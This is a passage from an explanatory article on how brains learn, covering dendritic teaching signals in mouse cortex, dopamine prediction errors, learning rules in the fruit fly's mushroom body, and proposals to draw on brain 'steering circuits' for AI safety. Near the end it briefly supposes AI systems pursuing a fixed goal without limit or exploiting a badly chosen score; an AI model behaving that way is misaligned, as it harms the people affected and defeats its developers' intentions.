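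Backpropagation needs neuron-specific signals, but so do several other algorithms. Francioni and colleagues also found that the dendritic signals followed changes in the error rather than the error itself, which fits standard backpropagation poorly.

In this task, the error share δ that backpropagation would assign to a P+ neuron is proportional to the distance between the pattern and the target. If the pattern drifts from 60 to 75 degrees away from the target, the neuron's error share stays positive and grows by a quarter, because more activity from that neuron would now help more. In the mice, the dendrites of P+ neurons amplified events less while the error was growing.

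Francioni and colleagues note that their results could also fit target propagation, an algorithm in which feedback gives each neuron a target level of activity instead of an error. The neuron's synapses then change to bring its activity closer to that target. In a network with several layers, this algorithm does not require the forward and backward weights to match.

Other parts of backpropagation are untested. The algorithm calculates the errors of one layer from those of the next, but the team recorded a single area and does not know where the dendritic signals come from. They could come from higher areas, neuromodulators or local circuits. Neurons outside the two groups did not control the pattern, but they showed similar signals if their activity was correlated with that of P+ or P− neurons. Backpropagation could produce this if those neurons influenced the P+ or P− neurons, but so could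 any input that correlated neurons share.

Most importantly, the team did not observe the synapses. The dendritic signals predicted which neurons would become more or less active over the following days, but the team acknowledges that the signals might support ongoing computation instead of changing synaptic weights. Showing that they guide learning would require linking a dendritic signal to a later change in particular synapses of the same neuron.

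Daie and colleagues used backpropagation to train simulated networks, which learned within tens of trials and changed the activity of only a few neurons, much as the mice did. This happened whether the plastic synapses were inside the simulated motor cortex or upstream of it. Fast, selective learning is therefore compatible with backpropagation but not distinctive of it, so such a match would not show that mice learn by backpropagation.

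### Surprise and correction in other dendrites

Other recordings from layer 5 dendrites suggest a less specific signal. In *Unsigned temporal difference errors in cortical L5 dendrites during learning* (2024), Schoenfeld, Kollmorgen and colleagues trained eight mice to tell coarse sandpaper from smooth with their whiskers. The mice got water for licking after one texture and a burst of noise for licking after the other. The team filmed the dendritic tufts of 42 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch as the mice became experts, which took about 1,200 trials on average.

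Some branches responded when novice mice received water, but responded less as the mice improved. Over the course of learning, others responded more when the mice heard the cue at the start of a trial or touched the sandpaper. But even in expert mice, the tufts responded in much the same way to the rewarded and the unrewarded texture.

The team concluded that these signals are unsigned, meaning they reflect the size of a surprise but not whether it is good or bad. If an expert mouse expects half a drop of water on average before the touch, the rewarded texture raises that expectation by half a drop and the other texture lowers it by the same amount. A signed signal would be +0.5 for the rewarded texture and −0.5 for the other, whereas an unsigned signal would be 0.5 for both.

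In the team's model, the unsigned signal marks important moments. It cannot specify whether a neuron should become more or less active, but synapses in the tuft strengthen if the neuron tends to be active at those moments. This amplifies the neurons that carry useful information. The same signal can affect neurons differently because each combines it with its own activity.

Five other mice trained while light suppressed the apical dendrites for the two seconds around each trial's outcome. None became an expert in 1,800 trials, and their average score was 62 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. After the suppression stopped, they needed about 1,200 more trials to become experts, roughly as many as untreated mice need from the start. The light did not affect their licking or whisking. The suppression seems to have prevented almost all learning, rather than hiding what the mice had learned.

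Schoenfeld and colleagues, like Francioni and colleagues, found that mice need their apical dendrites to learn, but the two groups disagree about what the dendrites signal. Their experiments differed in brain area, task and measurement. Francioni and colleagues removed the part of each dendritic event that they could predict from the cell body, while Schoenfeld and colleagues analysed the dendritic activity as a whole. Schoenfeld's group also did not know each neuron's role in the task, so they could not run the same test for opposing signals. Both kinds of signal could exist, perhaps in the same cells.

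Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, found a different result in the frontal cortex. Mice learned to lick a left or right spout depending on a sound. The team then moved both spouts to the right, so a mouse that used its old movement to reach for the right spout hit the left one. After a miss, some mice immediately tried again with a better-aimed lick, but on other trials they gave up.

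A small set of tuft dendrites was strongly active when a mouse missed the spout and then corrected itself. These dendrites were much less active when it made the same error and gave up. The cell bodies were most active on correct trials. The dendritic signal peaked about a fifth of a second after the corrective lick reached the spout, so it could not have caused the lick, but it could still help store the improved movement.

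This signal is more selective than an error signal, since it also depends on how the animal responds to the error. It might mark the neurons responsible for a successful correction, but Scheib and colleagues did not test whether suppressing it impairs learning. They also labelled so many cells that they could not trace each dendrite to its cell body. Together, the three studies make it likely that apical dendrites contribute to learning in several parts of the cortex, but they do not yet identify a single learning algorithm.

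### Dopamine as a broadcast error

The best-known teaching signal in the brain is a broadcast one. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys with a quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from rewards. This quantity is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

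Here V(s) is the future reward the animal expects in its present situation s, r is the reward it receives next, and V(s′) is the future reward it expects in the next situation, s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula extends the term r − r̄ in the reward-modulated rule to include changes in expectation as well as rewards.

Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. The table shows the error before and after the monkey learns this.

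| Event | Calculation of δ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 |
| Light, after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 | +1 |
| Juice, after learning | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| No juice when expected | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

The dopamine neurons followed this pattern. At first they fired in response to the juice. After training they fired in response to the signal that predicted the juice, and when the juice didn't arrive, they fell silent at about the time it was due.

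Experiments on synapses show how such a signal could act. Piette and colleagues report that eligibility traces last about one second at synapses from the cortex to the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. At some synapses in the hippocampus, a neuromodulator can arrive up to ten minutes after the activity. Recordings of the dopamine signal and its effects on plasticity thus both support the dopamine theory. In the fruit fly, researchers can study the signal and its effects in one mapped circuit.

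*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong and colleagues, 2022) presents the main challenge to the standard theory, in which an animal learns to predict a reward from a cue. Jeong and colleagues propose that the animal instead looks back from a reward and works out which earlier events precede it more often than expected by chance. Dopamine would then signal that an event is important enough to search for its causes. The two theories make similar predictions for simple training with a light and juice, so the older experiments could not distinguish between them.

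The two theories make different predictions when rewards arrive at random. The standard theory predicts that the response to an unpredictable drop of sugar water should stay the same or shrink as a mouse comes to expect rewards in that setting. The backward-looking theory predicts that it should grow, and Jeong and colleagues found that it did. But Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested mice in a task with extra rewards. Mice responded less to a cue if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if another cue announced them. Temporal-difference models could explain this if they suitably represented the waiting time between trials, while the backward-looking model could not.

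The temporal-difference error remains the leading account, though its success depends partly on how modellers define the situations s. Changing the assumed situations can reconcile a rule with data that seemed to contradict it, which is another case of underdetermination. The dispute is also about what the broadcast signal means. Neither theory provides the separate error for each neuron that backpropagation requires.

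### What wiring maps could add

So far, neuroscientists have learned more about learning rules from these experiments than from the large maps. The like-to-like connections and matching synapse sizes in the mouse maps could result from Hebbian learning, backpropagation or several other rules. Blocking a neuron's spikes showed that a single cell uses at least two rules, and changing a neuron's voltage ruled out one version of the hippocampal rule. These experiments were more informative because researchers watched the changes happen and interfered with them, and the number of neurons mattered little.

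However, each experiment measured only some of the ingredients of a learning rule. Wright and colleagues followed inputs, spikes and synapses but no teaching signal, while Francioni and colleagues measured a possible teaching signal but no synapses. A wiring map could fill a different gap by showing where an input comes from, which live imaging seldom reveals. The glutamate sensor shows that a signal has reached a synapse, but not which neuron sent it.

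Researchers have begun to combine the two methods by filming synapses in a living mouse and then finding the same ones under an electron microscope. World Wide's *Apical Dendrites* describes a team that did this in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement, to study how new spines form near clusters of strengthened ones. The electron microscope can show whether a new spine has a working synapse and which axon it touches. If the imaged volume were large enough, researchers could trace that axon to its cell body and learn whether neighbouring synapses that strengthen together receive signals from related neurons.

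Mapping the wiring around the P+ and P− neurons that Francioni and colleagues trained would help to explain why the two groups had opposing signals. If different axons reached the tufts of each group, those axons would be good candidates for carrying the teaching signal. If the same axons reached both, the opposing signals would need another explanation, such as local inhibition or differences in synaptic strength. Because the neurons were assigned to groups at random, the groups' wiring is unlikely to have differed before training, so a consistent difference afterwards would probably be a result of learning.

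Existing maps could test whether the two rules that Wright and colleagues found apply more widely. When an axon forms two synapses on the basal dendrites of one cell, their shared history should give them similar sizes. If one of the two is on an apical dendrite, its size should depend on neighbouring synapses, and the two sizes should match less closely. The full MICrONS map should contain many more pairs than the smaller map that Dorkenwald and colleagues used. A clear difference between the two kinds of pair would extend the finding to another brain area. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because neighbouring synapses might be active at the same times as the cell.

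The timing of a map matters too. Klimmt, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses*, tracked inhibitory synapses in the hippocampus of living mice for 13 days. Those on the cell body came and went fastest, lasting almost five days less on average over a 12-day period than those on the dendrites. Fear learning rearranged the inhibitory synapses on the dendrites, while those at the start of the axon, where spikes begin, became more stable. In a region that changes this quickly, a map made as long after recording as the MICrONS map was would lack many of the inhibitory synapses present during learning.

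## The fruit fly's memory centre, where several kinds of evidence combine

The mushroom body, the part of the fruit fly's brain that stores memories of smells, provides the strongest evidence so far that wiring, physiology and behaviour can together reveal a learning rule. Researchers know which cells carry the teaching signal, which synapses it changes and how those changes alter behaviour. No experiment in the cortex has yet measured a neuron's inputs, its teaching signal and the resulting changes in its synapses together, but work on the mushroom body has come much closer.

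### The circuit

A fly has a mushroom body in each half of its brain. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) maps one of them at the level of single synapses. Each mushroom body has about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, which receive information about smells from about 150 other neurons. Each Kenyon cell receives input from six of these on average and fires only if several are active at once. Inhibition also spreads across all the Kenyon cells, so a given odour activates only about 5 per cent of them.

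The axons of the Kenyon cells run side by side and form synapses with output neurons. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* (2014) reports that activating particular output neurons with light attracted or repelled flies, depending on the neurons.

More than 150 dopamine neurons also reach these axons. They fall into two main groups, one signalling mostly punishment and the other mostly reward. Each type of dopamine neuron covers a particular stretch of the Kenyon cell axons, matching the stretch where certain output neurons have their dendrites. These stretches divide the bundle into 15 compartments. A single Kenyon cell passes through about five of them, so different dopamine neurons can separately change the same odour's effect in each.

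### One learning episode

Suppose a fly smells an odour and then gets an electric shock.

1. The odour activates about 100 of the 2,000 Kenyon cells.
2. The shock activates dopamine neurons, including one that serves a compartment whose output neuron promotes approach.
3. The dopamine weakens the synapses from the 100 active Kenyon cells to that output neuron. Synapses from the silent cells stay as they were.
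4. When the fly meets the odour again, the output neuron responds less. This neuron normally inhibits other output neurons that promote avoidance, so they now respond more, and the fly turns away.

Reward works in the same way in other compartments, where the output neurons promote avoidance. Weakening their response makes the odour more attractive.

In symbols, the basic rule is

Δw = −η · x · d

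where x is the activity of the Kenyon cell and d is the amount of dopamine in the compartment. The rule resembles the reward-modulated rule, with two differences. The minus sign means that synapses weaken, and the activity of the output neuron, y, is missing. It is therefore not a Hebbian rule.

A simple calculation shows why the memory is specific to one odour. Suppose the odour activates 100 Kenyon cells, every synapse starts with a weight of 1, and the output neuron adds up its inputs. Its response to the odour is then 100. If training weakens the active synapses by 80 per cent, the response falls to 20. An unrelated odour also activates about 100 Kenyon cells, but by chance only about five of them also respond to the trained odour, so the response is still 95 + 5 × 0.2 = 96. A similar odour that shares half the cells would produce a response of 60, and the fly would partly avoid it too.

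### The evidence for the rule

The first clues came from genetic studies in the early 1980s, which linked poor odour learning to mutations in enzymes that control cAMP, a signalling molecule inside cells. *Reciprocal synapses between mushroom body and dopamine neurons* (2017) describes one of these enzymes as a coincidence detector that responds when signals about an odour and a punishment reach a Kenyon cell together.

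*Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles* (2014) showed that flies can learn without an odour. Researchers used warmth to activate engineered Kenyon cells and then gave the flies a shock. The flies learned to avoid the activation, but not if the shock came first or if five minutes separated the two events.

Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015), in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*, then measured the change at the synapses directly. They controlled both x and d by presenting an odour and activating chosen dopamine neurons with light in place of a punishment, and they recorded the electrical input to an output neuron before and after. According to Neuroscience News' *Observing Synaptic Plasticity While Flies Learn*, the input evoked by the trained odour fell by about 80 per cent on average, while the input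 evoked by control odours did not show this drop. The weakening depended on the order of the odour and the dopamine activation, and dopamine acted only within its own compartment.

The order of events can do more than decide whether the fly learns. Handler, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct Dopamine Receptor Pathways Underlie the Temporal Sensitivity of Associative Learning*, recorded neural activity and behaviour at the same time. When they activated reward neurons just after an odour, flies came to like it. When they activated the same neurons just before the odour, flies came to avoid it. Rockefeller University's *Learning from experience is all in the timing* puts the difference at only one or two seconds. Two dopamine receptors on different chemical pathways help to determine whether the synapses weaken or strengthen. The rule therefore needs another factor:

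Δw = −η · k(t) · x · d

Here t is the delay from odour to dopamine, and k(t) is positive if the odour comes first and negative if the dopamine does.

This reversal seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which flies learned nothing when the shock came before the Kenyon cells' activity. Differences between compartments might explain the conflict. *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body* (2022) presents a model in which the reversal works only where the output neuron inhibits its own dopamine neuron.

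There is good evidence that compartments differ in other ways. Aso, Herb and colleagues (2012), in *Three Dopamine Pathways Induce Aversive Odor Memories with Different Stability*, found that three kinds of dopamine neuron each contributed to the memory of a shock, but the memories lasted for different lengths of time. Aso and Rubin (2016), in *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, compared more types by activating them one at a time. The memories differed in how much training they needed, how fast they faded and how easily new learning replaced them. So the mushroom body has several related learning rules, with different values of η and different forms of k(t).

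Even within a compartment, the formula describes the overall effect on an output neuron better than it describes each synapse. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* (2023) examined the small swellings along Kenyon cell axons where synapses form. After training, the calcium signal grew in some swellings and shrank in others, even on the same axon, depending on its initial size.

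### What the wiring maps added

The rule leaves open where d comes from. The 2020 map made it unlikely that dopamine neurons report only rewards and punishments from the outside world. Li and colleagues found that 31 of the 34 types of output neuron connect directly to dopamine neurons, reaching all five in the punishment group and 99 of the 150 in the reward group. Through these connections, what a fly has already learned can influence what it learns next.

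*Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila* (2023) describes this feedback as a potential basis for second-order conditioning, in which a fly that has learned to fear one odour learns to fear a second odour paired with the first, without any further shock.

The feedback may also explain how repeated training produces long-term memory. The output neuron in the learning episode above inhibits the dopamine neurons of two compartments that store lasting memories of punishment. The first few shocks weaken the output neuron's response to the odour, so it inhibits those dopamine neurons less in later trials. They can then respond more and start to form a memory in their own compartments. An earlier experiment supports this account, since activating the output neuron with light during later trials impaired long-term memory.

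The map also showed that many compartments contain several subtypes of dopamine neuron with different inputs and, often, different targets. A compartment may therefore receive more than the single teaching signal researchers had assumed. In one compartment, earlier experiments had puzzlingly linked the same dopamine neurons to both reward and punishment. Li and colleagues found two subtypes there. One shares inputs with known punishment neurons and the other with known reward neurons, and they connect preferentially with different Kenyon cells.

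The map also provides evidence about credit assignment. The team compared pairs of compartments and found that those whose output neurons had similar targets tended to have dopamine neurons with similar inputs. The wiring thus seems to send related teaching signals to the parts of the circuit that control related behaviour.

An earlier map of part of the mushroom body, *A connectome of a learning and memory center* (2017), showed that dopamine neurons synapse directly onto output neurons. *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons* (Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that activating all the reward neurons at once repels flies immediately, even though it teaches them to like whatever odour is present. The direct synapses help to explain this, because the dopamine neurons probably excite the output neurons that promote avoidance while weakening those neurons' inputs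 from the Kenyon cells. Someone who recorded only the immediate response could get the sign of the learning rule wrong.

But the map does not establish what effect a connection has. Many of the output neurons that provide feedback release glutamate, which can excite or inhibit depending on the receptor. Li and colleagues think the biggest uncertainty is which inputs fire together, since many synapses have little effect if they are never active at the same time. Their map also covered only part of the brain, so they had to find the missing branches of some neurons in another dataset. The complete fly maps published since include the regions theirs left out.

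### Comparing reward with expectation

If feedback carries what the fly has learned, dopamine neurons could use it to compare a reward with the reward the fly expected. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, looked for behavioural evidence of this comparison. They put single flies in a Y-shaped arena with clean air in one arm and a different odour in each of the other two. When a fly reached the end of an arm with an odour, they sometimes rewarded it with a flash of light that activated its sugar-sensing neurons. Each of 18 flies made 240 choices, and the chance of reward for each odour changed after every 80 choices.

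The flies divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards they had received from each odour. Monkeys, mice and honeybees do the same. Earlier theoretical work had proved that this pattern, called matching, results from rules that subtract an expected value from the reward signal, the sensory signal or both. With an expected reward, the rule is

Δw = −η · x · (R − E[R])

where R is the reward and E[R] is its recent average. In this task, w is the strength of a synapse onto an output neuron that makes the fly reject the odour. Suppose η is 0.1, x is 1 and the fly expects a reward of 0.6. A reward of 1 changes the weight by −0.04, and no reward changes it by +0.06. Without the expectation, the changes would be −0.1 and 0. Synapses could then only weaken, and a fly that sometimes got rewards from both odours would end up choosing them about equally.

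The team fitted these rules to the flies' choices. Rules with an expectation generally fitted better than the rule without one, but the fits did not clearly show whether the flies subtracted an expected reward or an expected odour signal. To distinguish the two, the team rewarded flies by activating the dopamine neurons directly, which bypasses any earlier subtraction of expected reward. If the flies relied on that subtraction, they should now behave as if they had the simple rule, but they should still learn well if they subtracted an expected odour signal.

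When only one odour brought a reward, simulations of the simple rule predicted that flies would choose that odour at most about 75 per cent of the time. A rough calculation gives the same figure, assuming that a trained fly always accepts the rewarded odour but accepts the other one half the time. If the fly meets each odour first equally often, and goes to the other arm after a rejection, it ends up at the rewarded odour in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent of trials. Real flies levelled off near this value. When the odours brought rewards 80 and 20 per cent of the time, the flies showed no significant preference, as the simple rule also predicted. Flies that received the sugar signal learned both tasks well.

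Weak stimulation of the dopamine neurons is an unlikely explanation, because the two kinds of reward taught flies about equally well in a different arena. But Rajagopalan and colleagues did not record from the dopamine neurons during the task, so they inferred the subtraction from behaviour. They suggest that feedback from the output neurons could carry the expected reward, perhaps through an intermediate inhibitory neuron.

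If so, the fly's signal would differ from the temporal-difference error in monkeys. The output neurons respond to an odour while it is present, so the expectation would end when the odour did. A dopamine neuron could not then stop firing when a delayed reward failed to arrive. This may be why studies in which the cue and reinforcement overlapped found signs of expectation in fly dopamine neurons, while one study that separated the two in time found none.

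### A rule that includes forgetting

The method that Rajagopalan and colleagues used could not test whether a synapse's current weight affects how it changes. Mehta and colleagues applied their more flexible fitting method to the same 18 flies. Their model has the opposite sign, so that a larger w makes the fly more likely to accept an odour:

Δw = η · x · (R − E[R]) − λ · w

The last term makes every weight shrink a little at each step, whether or not the fly smells the odour. Adding a term in w clearly improved the predictions (p = 0.00005), and its fitted coefficient was negative. This is evidence of active forgetting, which other experiments on flies had already suggested. The fitted values imply that forgetting is somewhat slower than learning.

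The forgetting term lets weights fall, so even a simple rule can change them in both directions, and the fly might not need to compute an expected reward. Mehta and colleagues found that including the expectation still improved the fit for most flies, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). Stronger evidence for an expectation comes from the experiment in which directly activating dopamine neurons changed how flies learned.

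Another reason for caution about the decay term is that, in the team's simulations, models that predicted choices well sometimes got the synaptic weights badly wrong. The real synapses weaken when the fly learns, so a fading memory could mean that they are regaining strength. The behavioural fit shows that a learned preference fades, but finding out how would require measuring the synapses.

### What researchers knew before the map

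The main discoveries came in this order.

| Year | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–84 | Odour learning depends on cAMP signalling | Mutant flies |
| 2012 | Separate dopamine pathways produce memories of different stability | Blocking and activating neurons |
| 2014 | Output neurons promote approach or avoidance | Activating neurons with light |
| 2015 | Odour followed by dopamine weakens the active synapses | Electrical recording |
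| 2016 | Compartments learn by different rules | Activating neurons, behaviour |
| 2019 | Reversing the order reverses the change | Recording activity and behaviour |
| 2020 | Most output neurons send feedback to dopamine neurons | Wiring map |
| 2023 | Learning depends on expected reward | Choices, activating neurons |
| 2024 | Learned preferences actively fade | Fitting a model to choices |

Researchers thus knew the core of the rule before the 2020 map. They had still needed anatomy, because light microscopy revealed the compartments and showed which dopamine neuron to pair with which output neuron in experiments. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis relied heavily on this earlier catalogue of cell types and on decades of work linking the mushroom body to behaviour.

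The complete map shows dopamine neurons contacting the Kenyon cells next to their synapses with output neurons. From this alone, a theorist might well have guessed part of the rule, that dopamine controls plasticity at those synapses. But the map does not show that the synapses weaken, that the output neuron's own activity is unnecessary, or that changing the timing by a second or two can reverse the effect. It has been more useful for explaining where the teaching signal comes from, which was harder to work out by recording one cell type at a time.

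### What carries over to the cortex

Much of this success depended on advantages that the cortex lacks. The fly's circuit is shallow, with only two synapses between the antenna and the mushroom body, and the best-understood learning happens in a single layer of synapses beyond that. Because each output neuron influences approach or avoidance fairly directly, a dopamine signal to its compartment is enough to push behaviour in the right direction. Credit assignment is much harder in the cortex, where a synapse may affect behaviour only through many layers and loops. The mushroom body therefore offers little evidence about whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, since the fly's main learning problem there does not require it.

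Experimenters can also find the same types of cell in every fly, and several types of punishment neuron have only one cell on each side of the brain. Genetic tools let a laboratory activate one type in one group of flies, record its partner in another group, and combine the results. Researchers cannot match neurons in the cortex between mice in this way, so results from different mice are harder to combine.

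The third advantage is that the teaching signal has a known source. Hige and colleagues knew which neurons released the dopamine, so they could produce the signal at will. The neuron-specific signals that Francioni and colleagues found in cortical dendrites have no known source, so experimenters cannot yet switch them on to see which synapses change.

Other parts of the mammalian brain resemble the mushroom body more closely. Li and colleagues point to the cerebellum, where many small neurons carry sparse sensory signals along parallel fibres to large output neurons, and a separate set of fibres delivers the teaching signal. The findings on dopamine may also be relevant to the striatum, where dopamine acts on synapses that help select actions. In both regions, researchers already have a good idea where to look for the teaching signal.

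The fly offers cortex researchers a strategy more than a learning rule they can copy. The fly's rule does not depend on postsynaptic activity, and neither does the rule for place cells in the hippocampus. The compartments of the fly's memory centre follow different rules, much as the apical and basal dendrites of a cortical neuron seem to. Despite the fly's advantages, the field still has to work out how the molecular, structural and functional levels combine to control the behaviour of a single fly, according to *Future avenues in Drosophila mushroom body research* (2024).

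## Which brain algorithms a map would reveal, and what AI could take from them

Byrnes thinks the human brain separates the circuits that learn from those that send teaching signals, as the fly's mushroom body does on a far smaller scale. In his theory, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum run general learning algorithms and contain little knowledge at birth. Steering circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, generate innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company, and send rewards and other teaching signals to the learning systems. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports his rough estimate that the learning systems make up 96 per cent of the brain.

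### Why Byrnes wants maps of the steering circuits

A map of the cortex mostly records trained parameters. If Byrnes is right, evolution designed the wiring of the steering circuits, so a map of them would come much closer to showing the algorithm itself. He expects hundreds of special-purpose circuits there. Researchers have studied the hunger circuits closely because of obesity but have neglected most of the others, and a cheap map would cover them all at once. People would still have to interpret the wiring and test their interpretations. Byrnes would also prefer a human map, because human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

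Byrnes thinks it would be safer to understand the steering circuits before the cortex. In his view, the cortex's learning algorithm is the main ingredient of human intelligence, and once researchers understood it, someone would soon build AI more capable than people. If researchers didn't yet understand the steering circuits, developers might want to give such an AI compassion but not know how. Most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms instead study how rewards change the learning systems, and pay less attention to how the brain computes those rewards. Byrnes therefore thinks it is good news that maps will probably reveal little about how the cortex learns.

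This argument assumes that the most powerful AI will use brain-like learning algorithms. Byrnes expects large language models to stall before reaching that point, but he accepts that if they don't, they will probably get there too soon for research on the cortex to matter. He may also underestimate how much maps of the cortex could reveal. If these maps narrow down the cortex's learning rule as much as Marblestone hopes, mapping a whole brain would advance both kinds of knowledge at the same time.

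### What the variety of cell types suggests

If genes specify the steering circuits in detail and the learning systems only in outline, the steering circuits should need more kinds of cell. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews several recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort cells by the genes they use and so make it possible to check this. The atlases found the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, thalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a group of structures deep in the forebrain). The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum consist largely of repeated copies of the same types, although one neuroscientist had estimated in 2004 that the cortex alone might contain 1,000 types of neuron.

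Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law:

T ∝ Nᵇ

where N is the number of neurons in a region and T is the number of types. They find that b is below 1 in the learning systems and above 1 in the steering circuits. To illustrate with invented values, if b is 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons has only 1.6 times as many types. If b is 1.2, it has 16 times as many.

Marblestone explained to Patel why innate wiring would need so many cell types. For genes to connect one neuron to a particular partner without learning, the two cells need distinctive surface proteins that make them form a synapse when they touch. A larger cortex just needs more copies of the same cells, much as a programmer can add layers to a network by changing one number. Experiments also link particular cells to particular drives. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of steering cells can produce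 thirst, itch or nausea. In humans, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus and midbrain has caused shame, despair and extreme generosity.

The atlases are good evidence that genes specify these deep regions in more detail than the cortex, but weaker evidence that most of this detail serves to compute rewards. The brainstem also controls reflexes such as swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles in sequence and in time with the breath. Circuits like that might need many cell types even if they sent no signals to the learning systems. The thalamus fits the theory poorly because Byrnes counts it among the learning systems even though it has many cell types. Chen and Macosko also did not reach their interpretation independently. They credit Byrnes with inspiring it and thank him for help with the writing, although the atlas data do not depend on his theory.

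The atlases also revealed dozens of neuropeptide systems, many of which start in steering cells and act on receptors throughout the brain. An ordinary wiring map would miss these signals, as it did in the worm. Although maps may be most useful in the steering circuits, they may also leave out the most there, which makes molecular labels especially valuable for those circuits.

### How innate objectives could speed up learning

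Marblestone suspects that AI research has neglected objectives. If he is right, engineers have their own reason to study the steering circuits. Developers tend to choose mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next word. Evolution may have given different brain areas different objectives that switch on at different ages, forming a curriculum. For instance, an innate interest in eye contact could help infants learn from other people.

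An animal's objective can greatly change how many tries it needs to learn something. Suppose that finding food takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An animal that chooses at random, and gets no reward until it eats, will succeed about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰). If an innate drive also rewards each correct choice immediately, the animal needs about four tries per choice, or 40 in total. The learning rule can be the same in both cases. The animal with the drive needs fewer tries because evolution has already supplied information about which choices lead to food.

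But evolution could not have supplied information about things that did not exist, and people can feel ashamed of a remark on a podcast. Byrnes has proposed a way for innate drives to attach themselves to learned ideas. In Marblestone's example it works like this:

1. An innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them.
2. Meanwhile the cortex learns a concept of spiders, which becomes active at the sight of a spider or the sound of the word.
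3. Another area, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex.
4. When someone says "There's a spider on your back", the predictor becomes active, and the steering circuits can respond although they have never detected a spider.

The third step could use the error-driven rule, with the flinch as the target. The prediction would be w · x, where x is 1 when the spider concept is active. If w starts at zero and the learning rate η is 0.1, the prediction reaches 0.88 after 20 flinches. The genome only has to specify the flinch and the predictor, and the cortex supplies the concept.

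This mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it explains why people learn from so little data. The mice learned to distinguish textures without any reward, which suggests that some useful learning needs no elaborate drives. Language models also learned language without eye contact. Marblestone told Patel that a highly capable AI might need only a few drives, such as curiosity, while human-like ethics would need many more. If a few drives are enough for capability, the details of the steering circuits matter mainly for safety. But if Marblestone's hunch about efficiency is right, mapping those circuits would also make AI more capable, and Byrnes's preferred order of discovery would be less safe than it looks.

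### Proposals for AI safety

Mineault and colleagues, who include Marblestone, assessed eight ways neuroscience could make AI safer. Four would copy something from the brain: its senses, its wiring in a detailed simulation, its evolutionary history as a training curriculum, or its objectives. The other four would train AI on brain data, build models of human reasoning, simulate animals with bodies, or use neuroscientists' methods to inspect artificial networks. The team recommends copying selected properties rather than whole minds, because people wage wars and deceive each other.

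Their discussion of objectives is the most relevant to brain maps. An AI that pursues one fixed goal without limit could do great harm, whereas many human rewards shrink as a need is met. For example, water is very rewarding to a thirsty person, but soon stops being so as they drink. Rewards also have many components and change with age, so nobody can write them down from introspection.

The team suggests tracing the wiring that feeds the dopamine system, inferring rewards from behaviour, and calculating them from dopamine recordings. The calculation rearranges the temporal-difference error:

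r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

Suppose the recorded error δ is 0.5, γ is 1, and the animal's expectations before and after an event are 0.7 and 0.4. The reward r is then 0.8. But researchers also have to infer the expectations, and if the expectation before the event was 0.2 instead of 0.7, the reward was 0.3. Different dopamine neurons also carry different signals, which makes δ uncertain too.

Songbirds provide the best example so far of tracing an objective through the brain. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and compares its own attempts with that memory. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. The comparison comes from areas that resemble the cortex, so a learned memory defines the reward.

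Recordings of the cortex have been much less successful at identifying objectives. Researchers often train artificial networks on different objectives and check which network's activity best matches the brain's. Mineault and colleagues found that vision models' scores on Brain-Score, a prominent set of such tests, had barely changed in six years. In a study of people listening to podcasts in English, networks trained to predict the next word matched brain activity no better than networks trained to translate German into English. Different objectives can fit the same data equally well, as can different learning rules, which is a good reason to look for objectives in the circuits that compute them.

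Chen and Macosko later argued that aligning AI may be hard partly because developers add human preferences at the end of training and include nothing like the brain's many opposing drives. But they also pointed out that sugar and social media exploit human rewards much as an AI system exploits a badly chosen score. An AI with copied drives could therefore still find harmful shortcuts. Astera, which employs Byrnes, has started a neuroscience project that instead draws on Doris Tsao's ideas for vision systems that need less training because their architecture assumes that objects have surfaces.

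### A new learning rule

Whether any of this would make AI cheaper to train depends on which part of the cost it reduces:

training cost = examples × calculations per example × cost per calculation

Replacing backpropagation would only modestly reduce the computation needed per training example. For a typical layer, computing the output, sending errors back and computing the weight changes each take about the same amount of computation. A local rule such as Hebb's avoids only the second step, which saves about a third. To make training much cheaper, a new rule would have to need far fewer examples or run on far cheaper hardware, and still work in very large networks.

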